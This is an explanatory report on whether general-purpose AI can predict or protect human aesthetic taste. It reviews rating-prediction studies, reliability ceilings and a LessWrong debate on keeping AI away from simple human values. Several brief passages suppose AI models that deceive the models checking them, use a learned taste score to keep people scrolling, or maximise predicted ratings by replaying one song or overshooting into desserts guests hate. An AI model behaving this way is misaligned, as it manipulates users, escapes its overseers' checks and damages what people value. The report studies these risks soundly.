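# Can general-purpose AI learn or protect aesthetic judgment and other values produced by the senses?

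## What it means to learn a taste

Aesthetic judgments are verdicts on how good something is to look at, listen to, smell or taste. People make them quickly and mostly without reasons. A gallery visitor may find a painting beautiful but be unable to say why. Experiments can test whether an AI system, given this visitor's ratings of the last hundred paintings, can predict the rating of the next. AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, raises the related question of whether a system that cannot predict the rating could still avoid spoiling whatever the visitor enjoys.

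People give reasons for their tastes, but those reasons are poor evidence. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the experiment that first showed this. Researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, so people were asked to explain choosing the face they had rejected. They reported the swap in only 13% of those trials. In most, they accepted the wrong face and gave reasons for preferring it. Later experiments found similar results with sounds, touch, tastes and smells. Pupil size and behaviour also suggest that people register some swaps they never mention, so their explanations can omit things they noticed.

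In this report, the *evaluator* is the sensory and emotional machinery that turns a perceived thing into a judgment of how good it is. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, treats it as a function that takes in the Mona Lisa and returns "this is beautiful", while its owner knows little about the steps in between. Context is also an input. According to *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, viewers may find one painting more beautiful than another in one context and less beautiful in a different one. The machinery is also partly learned. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that the way people interpret art in museums is a practice that art history and criticism built up over time. A model that receives only the pixels therefore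 has only part of what the evaluator uses.

A *general learner* is a system trained on broad data and not built for one kind of judgment, such as a large vision model or a language model that also accepts images. Inside it, a picture becomes a long list of numbers, its *features*. To find out whether the features carry anything about taste, researchers usually leave them as they are and fit a weighted sum to people's ratings:

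predicted rating = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature and each w a weight. This is a *linear readout*. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) reports that such readouts recover a range of aesthetic attributes from general vision-language models, and that the same internal numbers help to predict one particular person's ratings.

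### Three meanings of "simple"

Arguments about whether a machine can learn or protect taste often depend on whether taste is simple, and people use "simple" in at least three senses.

They may mean that the evaluator has a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, and here the object would be every judgment the evaluator would ever give. Some proposed descriptions are very short. The mathematician George Birkhoff defined aesthetic measure as order divided by complexity, or M = O/C. A recent candidate is the sparsity of a neural network's activity, roughly how few of its units respond to a picture. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* found that sparsity at the best layer of the network explained between 8% and 18% of the variation in beauty ratings, depending on the set of faces or paintings.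 Most of the variation remains unexplained. Computing sparsity also requires a neural network, so whether the description is still short depends on whether it has to include the network.

Charlie Steiner raised the general form of that worry in a comment on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*. Simplicity depends on the language of description, so what is simple in an AI's internal representation may be complicated in a human's. Another commenter, TristanTrim, pointed to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape specified by one small equation. If human values were like that, they would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but still put exacting constraints on the world.

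Calling a taste simple may also mean that it is quick to learn, so that a model needs few ratings to predict the next one well. How many it needs depends on the learner as much as on the taste. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) predicted individual people's ratings of photographs with a linear readout on general models. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the person's own and 0 when the two are unrelated. A readout fitted only to the person's own ratings scored 0.325 with ten ratings and 0.606 with a hundred. When the readout started from weights fitted to 219 other people, it scored 0.640 on the same tastes with no ratings from the person and 0.648 with ten.

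The last meaning, *protecting a value*, is acting so as not to damage or replace what people care about, whether or not one can predict their judgments. A value might be simple in the sense that it is easy to protect. Q Home illustrates this with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose outputs look random. Making the generator produce a particular output may be a goal nobody can understand, let alone achieve, but the goal of preserving its algorithm, whatever that is, is easy to understand.

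The generator also shows that having a short description, being easy to learn and being easy to protect are separate properties. Its code may be only a few lines long, but if it is a good cryptographic generator, an observer who lacks the key cannot predict the next output from any practical number of past ones. Keeping it intact only requires leaving the file alone. The taste of a listener who likes whichever song they have heard most often also has a short description, and a model with access to the listening history would learn it from a handful of ratings. But whoever controls the playlist changes which song the listener likes, quite possibly without meaning to. So showing that taste has a short description would not establish how many ratings an engineer needs to collect, and a model may predict ratings well while the product that uses it is changing them.

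### How to score a prediction

Most studies report a correlation. For predicted ratings x and actual ratings y, with means x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation r between predicted and actual ratings runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Its square, r², is the share of the variance in the actual ratings that a linear function of the predictions accounts for. This is one sense of *explained variance*.

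Correlation ignores the scale. Suppose a person rates three paintings 2, 4 and 6, and a model predicts 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the three predictions are wrong. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) presents correlation alongside a stricter measure, predictive R². This is one minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the ratings from their mean. In this example, it is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. It falls below zero if the predictions are worse than guessing the mean every time.

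Ratings are noisy as well, so even a perfect model of the evaluator would miss some of them. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of the emotions that pictures evoke, describes the usual way to find out how many. Divide the raters at random into two halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across the images. Each half has only half the raters, so this figure understates how stable the full average is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

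r_full = 2·r_half / (1 + r_half)

If the two halves of the human ratings correlate at 0.978, their corrected *split-half reliability* is 0.989. This reliability determines the *noise ceiling*, the highest accuracy a model could reach.

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used general vision models to predict average beauty ratings of photographs. The mean correlation was 0.746 and the reliability was 0.989. They divided the square of the correlation by the square of the reliability, which gives about 0.57.

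0.746² / 0.989² = 0.557 / 0.978 ≈ 0.57

The models accounted for about 57% of the explainable variance. The readouts did not predict the other 43%, which came from something about those photographs that raised or lowered people's average ratings, not from noise.

*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* squares the reliability, but *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses the standard correction for attenuation, which divides by the unsquared reliability (and also corrects for noise in the predictions). The unsquared version is better supported in theory. Reliability is already a ratio of variances, true over observed, and Lage-Castellanos and colleagues derive the ceiling on a correlation as the square root of that ratio. With a reliability of 0.989 the choice barely matters, since squaring gives 0.57 and not squaring gives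 0.56. But on another set of images, where Conwell and colleagues had a correlation of 0.671 and a reliability of 0.862, squaring gives 0.61 and not squaring gives 0.52. Squaring is more generous, and a perfect model would score above 1 under it. Percentages of "explainable variance" from different papers are comparable only if the papers did the same division.

A ceiling helps show whether a low score comes from the model or from noisy data. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, the ratings of how aroused people felt were the least reliable, and split-half agreement was only 0.69 on one set of pictures. The best model reached 56% to 68% of the ceiling for arousal, so noise in the ratings could not account for the shortfall.

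The ceiling can be near 1 even when people disagree widely, because averaging hides their disagreement. If any two raters correlate at only 0.3, the average of a hundred such raters has a reliability of about 0.98, by the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula. A model can come close to that average and still be of little use to the visitor in the gallery.

The closest equivalent to a split-half test for one person is to ask for the same ratings again later. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked 30 people in their twenties to rate the same 45 photographs again after more than two weeks. Their AI system, which had interviewed each person and learned from 255 of the person's other ratings, came closer to the original ratings than the person's second ratings did. This result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each rating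 is a stable liking plus a random error. The gap between two ratings then contains two errors, while a prediction that exactly matched the stable liking would differ from the original rating by only one, so its typical miss would be smaller by a factor of √2. A model can therefore be some distance from a person's stable taste and still come closer to the original ratings than the retest does.

### Who studies this

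Three fields supply most of the evidence. Computational aesthetics, a branch of computer vision, builds methods that make aesthetic decisions much as people do, mainly by predicting ratings of photographs and paintings. Brachmann and Redies (2017), in *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics*, trace how the field moved from features that researchers designed by hand to features developed for other tasks. Datta and colleagues, for instance, computed 56 properties of 3,581 photographs, such as colourfulness and adherence to the rule of thirds. Dong and colleagues later took a network trained to recognise objects, fitted a classifier to its features, and beat an earlier method by about 10%, but nobody could tell which property of a photograph had mattered. Neuroaesthetics uses brain imaging to see which regions become active when people look at art and other aesthetic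 stimuli. Preference modelling, which is part of AI development, fits a score to people's ratings or choices, often to train another system with that score, which engineers call a *reward model*.

All three owe something to Gustav Fechner, who in 1876 tried to show that people prefer rectangles with the proportions of the golden ratio. Later researchers have doubted the finding, but his method of varying a stimulus and collecting judgments is still in use.

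### Predicting, experiencing and caring

Conwell and colleagues describe their vision models as machines that "only see and cannot feel", yet the models' predictions of human beauty ratings got more than halfway to the ceiling. A system can evidently predict a good deal about a feeling without having it. Correlations with human ratings cannot settle whether any AI system has experiences of its own.

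There is also a gap between a person's experience and the rating they give it afterwards. *A volitional account of aesthetic experience* notes that hundreds of articles report experiments in which people saw a stimulus briefly and rated its beauty or how much they liked it. It calls one popular interpretation of the results, that people find beautiful whatever is easy to process, "curiously simplistic". The experiments may have encouraged this interpretation. If a visitor who stands in front of a painting for twenty minutes and leaves in tears gives it a 6 out of 7, and so does a visitor who glances at it and approves, a model trained on the ratings cannot tell the two experiences apart.

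In the study by Abe and colleagues, asking people to describe their tastes improved predictions only slightly overall. A language model devised features with the help of the interviews, and adding them cut the average error by 2.3% compared with a network that learned from ratings alone. The error fell much more, by 21% on average, for photographs people had given top marks. The researchers acknowledge that some preferences are hard to put into words, and suggest that capturing them may take other kinds of data, such as signals from the body.

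Caring about a value is different from being able to predict it. For an AI system, caring can mean only that it acts so that the thing people value survives, whether or not it feels anything. Accurate prediction doesn't ensure this, because a system could use the same learned score to choose a birthday present or to find the picture most likely to keep someone scrolling. People also routinely care about what someone loves without being able to predict it. A father who has no idea which song his daughter will love next can still make sure that nobody throws out her records.

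## The case that people can only value what they can comprehend

The father can look after his daughter's records because records are simple. They stay where someone puts them, and there are only a few ways to ruin one. Q Home argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that everything people care about is simple in roughly this way. On this view, people by default care only about variables they could easily optimise or comprehend. A variable is anything about the world that can change, such as where a record is or how many people are in a room. Optimising a variable means changing it in the direction one wants.

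This argument uses "comprehend" in a weak sense, in which a person comprehends a thing if they can follow how it behaves under normal circumstances. A caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear because he knows what spears do, although he has no atomic theory. A person can also comprehend something they have never thought about, as long as they could follow its behavior if they encountered it.

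The argument for the principle is partly historical. People in the past couldn't have pursued anything that was too hard to influence or follow, so it couldn't have become one of their values. Newer values then grew out of older ones. People care about subtle pleasures because they resemble plain ones, and about elaborate notions of fairness because they resemble simple ones. Q Home adds that prehistoric people already valued friendship, love and adventure, and that enormous advances in knowledge have changed human values rather little. Something hard to comprehend is therefore unlikely to be a human value today unless it is connected to something simpler.

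That exception could be a large one. A taste for late Beethoven quartets might grow in many small steps from a liking for lullabies and end up far from it. Q Home doesn't limit the number of steps or how much complexity each may add. So the history is better evidence that values start simple than that they stay simple. Q Home argues separately that values stay simple because people want fairly simple lives, and chasing very complex variables would make life chaotic and unpleasant.

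Q Home also defends the principle on logical grounds, arguing that nobody can form a preference about something they cannot consider. When people seem to value something incomprehensible, they really value some property of it that they do comprehend. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that people comprehend something about whatever they value. The rest of the argument requires that what they value be easy to comprehend.

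### Putting variables in order

To make "easy" precise, Q Home starts with variables that describe what the senses take in and picks a few properties that make those variables easy to follow. A green ball, for example, is easy to follow if it moves continuously, changes direction smoothly, moves slowly compared with other things in view, and doesn't have countless separate parts. Q Home calls this set of properties X.

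The next step is to check how well the behaviour of every other variable fits X, including variables nobody can observe directly. This sorts all variables into classes V₁, V₂, … Vₙ, from the most comprehensible to the least. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, but no class should be empty and complexity should not jump suddenly. Variables in later classes behave under fewer constraints, so a model that uses them may predict more.

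The same list also shows how easily a variable can be optimised. Some variables describe actions, and sorting them gives A₁, A₂, … Aₙ. An action can optimise another variable if changes in the two go together, and how easily it does so depends on the action's place in the order. *Half-baked idea* (2025), an earlier post by Q Home, gives the example of walking, which people can use to change the distance between their body and their bed. Perhaps no normal activity controls the distance between two particular oxygen molecules.

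Q Home applies the ordering to diamonds:

| Variable | Would people care about it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Images of diamonds, and the clouds of atoms we call diamonds | Most likely | Easiest to see, handle and follow |
| Individual atoms inside a diamond | Less likely | Very small, so hard to interact with |
| Individual photons bouncing off a diamond | Less likely still | Very fast, though otherwise fairly comprehensible |
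| Quantum entanglement (a link between the states of particles) between a diamond's atoms and other objects | Least likely | Behaves too differently from everyday things |

The order matches common sense, but the diamond and its picture tie for first place. Q Home's comparison with hacking a video game leads to a similar tie. To get infinite lives, a player scans the game's memory, loses a life, and discards every stored number that didn't fall. After a few rounds of losing and gaining lives, the player often has at least two numbers left, one for the lives the character really has and one for the lives shown on the screen.

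To separate the two, Q Home would search for a model of the world made of V₁ variables, then for a more predictive one made of V₂ variables, and so on. One of the later models should contain a physical object that causes the images and behaves much like them.

Q Home calls the definition of optimisation incomplete, and the measure of comprehension also has a gap. If one variable is slow but has countless parts, and another is fast but has only one, which of them ranks as easier to comprehend depends on the relative weight of speed and number of parts. Q Home accepts that combining many properties into a single scale requires arbitrary choices and loses information, but hopes the loss is small because human comprehension does not seem, on introspection, to have very many dimensions.

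### The two premises and the trouble with the second

In the comments, Q Home reduces the argument to two premises:

- **A.** Human ability to comprehend and optimise things limits human values.
- **B.** The factors that make something easier or harder to comprehend or optimise are simple.

The conclusion is that an AI could avoid accidentally damaging human values without learning them in detail. Premise A, which the commenters David Manheim and TsviBT dispute, puts every value somewhere in the earlier classes. Premise B means that engineers could write a test for membership in those classes. They could then "draw a box around human values" and tell the AI to leave the contents alone, even if it doesn't know which of them are values. For example, an AI told to make cars pink could use paint, but it could not create an illusion of pink by arranging water droplets in the air, because individual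 droplets come much later in the order than spots of paint.

The box works only if changes to complicated variables can stay separate from the simple ones. Q Home thinks they can, because otherwise technology would already have destroyed the values people had before it. This is some evidence about technologies like paint and steam engines, but people built those slowly and could often give them up, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that searches hard for new ways to get things done.

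Taste is a problem for B. Verdicts such as "this song is beautiful" come from the evaluator, which Q Home considers much more advanced than people's general ability to comprehend things. Continuity, slowness and low number can't be used to tell which of two songs is beautiful. If the evaluator affects what people find easy to grasp or worth wanting, then a full list of the factors in B has to describe the evaluator, and the list is no longer short. Engineers would have to model taste before they could draw the box, which was meant to make modelling taste unnecessary.

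One of Q Home's answers is to count the evaluator as part of human comprehension, much as someone with an oracle for certain problems might count it as part of their problem-solving ability. This preserves A, since anything the evaluator can judge becomes comprehensible by definition, but it adds all the evaluator's complexity to what B says is simple. It also fits badly with a thought experiment in Q Home's profile notes, in which someone has a calculus-solving black box wired into their brain and still doesn't understand calculus. A gallery visitor who has to look at each painting to find out whether it is beautiful seems to be in the same position.

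The better answer is that human values depend only in limited ways on the brain's machinery. Q Home gives four reasons: people aren't very good at remembering exact experiences, like very different experiences, can't access each other's, and have few ways of controlling their own. For instance, a person can want the most delicious meal without knowing how the brain works out which foods taste better. Likewise, an AI can follow the rule "don't mess with human brains" without knowing what separates good films from bad ones.

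The argument about memory is weaker than it looks, because people recognise many things they cannot recall. Someone who could never describe their grandmother's soup may know at the first spoonful that a copy is wrong. The argument about control applies to people as they are now, with crude tools for changing what they experience. An AI that composes music for one listener all day would have much finer tools. The narrower claim that some broad protections don't depend on the details of taste still holds. An AI can leave people's music alone without a model of what makes it good, though it probably needs one to remaster a recording without spoiling it.

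Q Home also separates how stimulating, addictive or novel an experience is from how good it is. In this account, people could follow and adjust stimulation, addictiveness and novelty even in the Stone Age. Q Home identifies how good an experience is with aesthetic taste, and calls this a more complicated value "based on simpler values". Q Home doesn't say which simpler values those are or how taste comes out of them, so for aesthetics the step from old values to new ones is only asserted.

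### What Q Home has yet to prove

Much of the formal case is still a plan. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* describes a chain of AI models, the first made only of V₁ variables and each later one slightly more complicated. People would check the simplest models themselves, and each model would check that the next was not deceiving it. In the comments, Q Home lists the needed results as things "we prove", then adds that proving them would first require a full formalisation.

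The idea still needs a measure of complexity that works across different kinds of model and a way to find the same object in two models. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested the Kolmogorov structure function. For each program length, it gives the size of the smallest set that contains the data and can be described by a program of that length. Q Home thought something like it might provide the complexity measure, but not a way to find the same object. Given a long video of dogs, it would compare programs that describe sets of videos, but it wouldn't identify the part of a program that represents the dog.

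Q Home doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to the neural networks used in current AI systems. Q Home also describes the work as conceptual and says they have no mathematical skills, so someone else may have to write the proofs.

### Whether other minds would have the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is better developed and might supply part of what is missing. It holds that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. Most other animals and most machines would do well to keep the same summary of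 the cat.

The reviewed evidence was mixed on whether separately trained neural networks end up alike. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Networks learning a mathematical task also ended up with different representations, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

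Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has concepts that fully explain why the two parts are related. Alice can be sure that her concept Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever concepts he uses, exactly when two conditions hold:

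P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Under the first condition, X₁ carries no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. Under the second, either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature roughly satisfies both for two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium, since a thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk and the molecules are otherwise unrelated. The second condition is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his concept, and Alice's concept has to be recoverable from either. For many pairs X₁ and X₂, no Λ satisfies both conditions.

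Shared taste, the part of people's ratings that differs between pictures in the same way for everyone, appears to roughly meet both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the average beauty ratings that two random halves of a large group give to the same photographs. For the photographs in the study by Conwell and colleagues, either half's averages nearly determine the whole group's. Once the whole group's averages are known, the remaining differences between the halves depend mostly on who was in which half. A model that correctly predicts both halves and explains why they agree must therefore contain shared taste in some form. The theorem doesn't guarantee a convenient form, so a linear readout might still miss it, and the result covers only the pictures people rated. Private taste, the stable part of one person's ratings that departs from the group's, doesn't qualify in this way because other people's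 ratings don't reveal it. A model would have to learn it from that person's own repeated choices.

Q Home does not want to rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Q Home argues that even if an AI's concepts differ from ours, the things people can easily interact with still have a simple definition, which engineers can use to find them. But Charlie Steiner's worry about the language of description applies here too. Q Home replied that there are many scales of complexity and that humans and AI share all of them. Q Home gives no argument for this, and comes close to assuming the kind of agreement between minds that the proposal was meant to do without.

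Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, is similarly optimistic, but for a different reason. He proposes that human values are mainly concepts learned from language and culture. The brain learns to predict what a person sees, hears and reads, which places related concepts close together. Its reward system attaches good or bad feelings to some of these concepts, and the feelings spread to neighbouring ones. Food and warmth matter most to someone who lacks them, but once basic needs are met, learned concepts guide more of what people do. If this is right, an AI that learns from similar data should form similar concepts of value. Millidge calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

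Q Home claims that new values grow from old ones. The spread of feeling between concepts might explain how, but it doesn't quite fit the argument. On Millidge's account, repetition alone can link two concepts, which is how he explains propaganda. A listener might come to love a difficult kind of music because admired friends keep praising it, even if it doesn't resemble anything simpler that the listener already loved.

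Millidge's account suggests that AI can most easily learn the tastes that a culture has put into words. A language model can learn from text what critics call kitsch and which jazz recordings musicians revere. Millidge also sees no fundamental reason why networks could not learn flavour and smell as they have learned vision, given enough data. But a network that can tell two cheeses apart may be unable to predict which one a person prefers, because that depends partly on the body's basic rewards. Millidge counts it as an advantage that engineers don't have to copy those rewards into an AI, because the rewards often conflict with the values people profess. Leaving them out may be an advantage for honesty or fairness, but they are a large part of what a model would have to predict about someone's taste in cheese.

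## The case that sensory values are too intricate to extrapolate

Cheesemakers were improving their cheeses thousands of years before anyone knew about bacteria or taste receptors. David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, makes this point about food in general in the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*. People did not understand the chemistry of food or how the brain works, so they could not use that knowledge to make food delicious. They chose the foods they liked more and tried alternatives, and cooking traditions slowly got better at pleasing them. On this account, people successfully pursued something they did not comprehend, which Q Home's principle rules out.

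Q Home falls back on the weak sense of "comprehend", and also separates three things a person might care about: how food tastes, which chemicals produce which tastes, and whether the present link between chemicals and tastes is preserved. Caring about particular chemicals might require some knowledge of chemistry, but caring about the link does not, and an AI could respect it by not altering people's tongues.

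This answers part of the objection. A cook understands salt well enough to know that more of it makes soup saltier, but has to taste the soup to find out whether it is good with this much salt and this fish. Much of the progress Manheim describes probably came from changing a dish a little and keeping the change if people liked it, which requires someone to taste each version but doesn't require a theory of taste.

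### Sampling and extrapolating

Manheim agrees that people can sample foods and judge them, but he denies that this tells them much about foods they have not tried. Being able to sample some points, he writes, "does not imply that we know anything else about the distribution". People can extrapolate if they have enough data and some idea of which dimensions matter. But unless values are far simpler than he thinks, naive extrapolation fails more the further it goes from the samples. He considers this a central problem in AI alignment, possibly the central one.

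The condition about dimensions is easy to overlook. A model trained only on recipes, with no record of serving temperature, would give melted ice cream the same score as frozen. Manheim also doubts that taste stays the same over time. If it changes, a model fitted to last year's ratings is extrapolating even when it scores a familiar dish.

A made-up dessert shows how extrapolation can fail. Guests rate five versions, with sweetness x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each version's score equals its sweetness. A modeller fits the obvious line, f(x) = x. The guests' actual taste is

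g(x) = x − 0.001 · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

The second term is zero at all five sampled points, so f and g fit the ratings equally well.

| Sweetness | Model's score, f | Guests' score, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.28 |
| 10 | 10 | −20.24 |

Between the sampled points, the two functions differ by less than 0.004, so further ratings of ordinary desserts would not distinguish them unless the guests were extremely precise. If the kitchen can make desserts with a sweetness of up to 10, the model recommends 10, but the guests hate that and prefer a sweetness of about 6.

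The same construction works for any finite set of samples, with one factor (x − a) for each sampled point a. So the example proves that agreement on the samples does not by itself determine what happens at the maximum. It does not prove that anyone's taste looks like g. If g had a plus sign in place of the minus, it would fit the ratings just as well but reach 40.24 at a sweetness of 10, so the modeller would expect too little.

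The pessimist must therefore also assume that people's real tastes differ from a good learner's best guess by enough to matter in the region a search will reach, whereas the optimist must assume that those tastes resemble the functions a good learner favours.

The outcome also depends on how far the kitchen goes before it asks the guests again. If it stops at 6, it serves roughly the best dessert available, and the guests score it 0.72 below the forecast. That gap is a warning, provided their ratings are steady enough to show it. The disaster happens only if the kitchen jumps from 4 to 10 with nobody tasting in between.

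Q Home does offer a reason for optimism about learners. If human values can be learned, some bias towards simple answers must help, and it would be strange if that bias had nothing to do with the biases of human thought. Manheim calls that a very big "if", and adds that philosophers have tried for millennia to explain human values without agreeing. Their failure is weak evidence about taste, because neural networks learned to recognise cats from examples even though nobody ever wrote down a workable rule for doing so.

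 Being unable to put a value into words leaves open how hard it is to learn.

### Consulting a verdict and understanding it

Q Home would count the evaluator as part of human comprehension, but Manheim does not. He says people use it without comprehending it when they judge the options in front of them, and that they choose and then make up good-sounding reasons. His description fits well with the experiments in which people defended a choice of face they had never made.

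Q Home thinks this is a dispute about definitions, and asks for a case in which someone's values depend on knowing how the machinery works inside. A person can want the most delicious meal without knowing that, but anyone who has to supply the meal needs to know where the maximum is. In the dinner example, knowing only that both dessert functions have a maximum somewhere between 0 and 10 would not have prevented the failure.

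Manheim also accuses Q Home of confusing "can" with "should". Q Home had written that people "should be able to reason about" their values to pursue them. Manheim agrees that this would be ideal but doubts that it is true. Q Home probably meant that people logically must be able to reason about their values to pursue them, rather than that they ought to, so the accusation may rest on a misreading. The two still disagree about whether pursuing a value requires this ability. A baby who reaches for something sweet, for example, is pursuing it without having reasoned about sweetness.

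Manheim uses "values" to mean what people actually pursue when they have the options, and he does not assume that these pursuits are stable or coherent. Q Home answers that the complexity of human cognition must then limit how complex values can be, since cognition produces them. This is true, but the limit is loose, because a brain has about a hundred trillion connections, which allows very intricate tastes.

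### Values that point beyond what anyone has grasped

TsviBT, another commenter, thinks some values are provisional by nature because they point to things that nobody is supposed to be able to work out completely. Part of the point of having friends is that they are other minds, which a person never fully understands and which can always surprise. Fun similarly involves novelty, so it refers to things a person doesn't yet understand.

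Q Home again answers that people care only about the comprehensible properties of such things. TsviBT objects that this describes only how people carry out their values over short timescales. Q Home thinks TsviBT's idea of a value is more demanding than AI safety requires.

Music shows what each of them gets right. A listener can easily say they want the next album to surprise them, and an AI can respect that wish by not interfering with musicians. But the listener cannot say which albums would surprise them, and a model of everything they have liked so far may point towards more of the same. Even "the same" is hard to define. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, passes on a summary of an essay on this problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the summary, people do not want to tire of breathing, but they do want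 to tire of replaying one level of a video game, and they do not want a slight change in the colour of the pixels to make it count as a new game.

People may also want to change what they are able to enjoy. The commenter TristanTrim suggests that someone with fairly simple preferences could still want to become a person with more exacting ones, and could repeat this indefinitely. Q Home accepts this and says the principle has to hold only for the values people have now. But a system that protected those values too rigidly would hinder people who want to change them, for example by taking a course in wine tasting.

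TsviBT worries more generally that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would have to think in new ways, so human values would need to keep their meaning when the AI's concepts changed. TsviBT also doubts that engineers could tell which concepts an AI was using, especially if they had to forbid certain concepts without using them in the description. Q Home assumes an AI that builds its concepts in a special language, where each concept's complexity can be measured. TsviBT replies that making such an AI useful as well is almost the whole alignment problem again.

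### One process, many drives

Yudkowsky's older argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains where the intricacy might come from. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. A single drive to leave copies would have been enough in principle, but early brains could not have used it because no animal could foresee that eating fat in autumn would lead to offspring in summer. So evolution produced brains with more immediate rewards, such as the taste of an apple, that usually went along with reproduction. When humans became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. The result was "a thousand shards of desire", including tastes for novelty and elegance, which people now follow whether or not they help anyone reproduce.

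Q Home cites the same essay for the opposite case, because it traces human values to the limits of early brains. Both readings are reasonable. Each drive may have started simple, as a liking for sugar did, but a thousand of them combine in a complicated way when someone forms a single judgment of a meal. The essay doesn't explain how they combine.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can guess what others feel by using their own brains as a template, but an AI does not start with a brain like theirs. It cannot work out what people find funny by asking what it would find funny, so it has to learn about them from outside. Human values also depend on accidents of culture. The ideas that shaped them spread partly for reasons unrelated to merit, and a different species would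 have responded differently to the same history.

An AI without a template can still learn, though with more difficulty, as the linear readouts of beauty ratings show. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with what an AI would come to want, and an accurate model of human taste would not determine that.

The book's example of unpredictability is ice cream. According to Yudkowsky, aliens who knew that humans evolved to seek energy and salt might predict a taste for bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not predict ice cream. In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), the blogger Signore Galilei describes buying a jar of rendered bear fat and serving the aliens' dish at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. *And it was surprisingly good*, the version of the post with readers' comments, gives the ratings of the six people who filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both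 averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10.

The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and were comparing it with ice cream from memory, so the tie is weak evidence. Yudkowsky responded that the dish is not a popular treat in supermarkets. Other commenters pointed out that people can't farm bears the way they farm cows, and that cream is easier than pure fat to digest in quantity. The aliens' crude theory does seem to have predicted a food that some people enjoy. Predicting which treats are popular in supermarkets would take many more facts, some unrelated to taste.

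One commenter gave examples of tastes that change with knowledge. Raw pork disgusts people who fear parasites, but Germans who trust the meat happily eat it in sandwiches. The same commenter lost the urge to gorge on sweets after paying attention to how sick they made him feel. These examples support Manheim's doubt that tastes stay fixed, but they also suggest that some changes in taste have causes a model could learn.

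### Whether a small error ruins everything

Intricacy alone would not make errors disastrous. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* separates the claim that human values cannot be summed up in a few simple rules from the claim that they are fragile. Fragility means that losing even a small part of the rules could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, just as dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. A second entry under the same title limits the complexity claim to an AI that must act well "without further looking at humans", so the claim does not cover an AI that keeps consulting people, as a cook might keep asking the guests.

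The telephone comparison assumes much of what it is meant to illustrate, because a nearly correct telephone number is useless, whereas soup with nine-tenths of the salt is nearly as good. Yudkowsky makes a more careful claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that some single omissions, but not all, would destroy nearly all value. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values except boredom, and so replays one excellent experience for ever. He expects most goal-driven minds to explore only while it helps them find better options, then keep using the best one they have found.

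A model of taste could predict a listener's rating of every song perfectly and still play the same song all day, if its only aim were to maximise the rating of the next song. Ratings of single songs leave out what the listener wants from an afternoon of music.

One commenter on the essay argued that intricate values might be replaceable. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, but anyone who knew that the aim was to win could build a different function for that purpose. Another commenter answered that a Deep Blue that loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake would not accept the replacement. Taste is closer to the second case, because people who love Bach do not love his music as a means to having descendants. An engineer therefore could not reconstruct their taste from the goal of reproduction.

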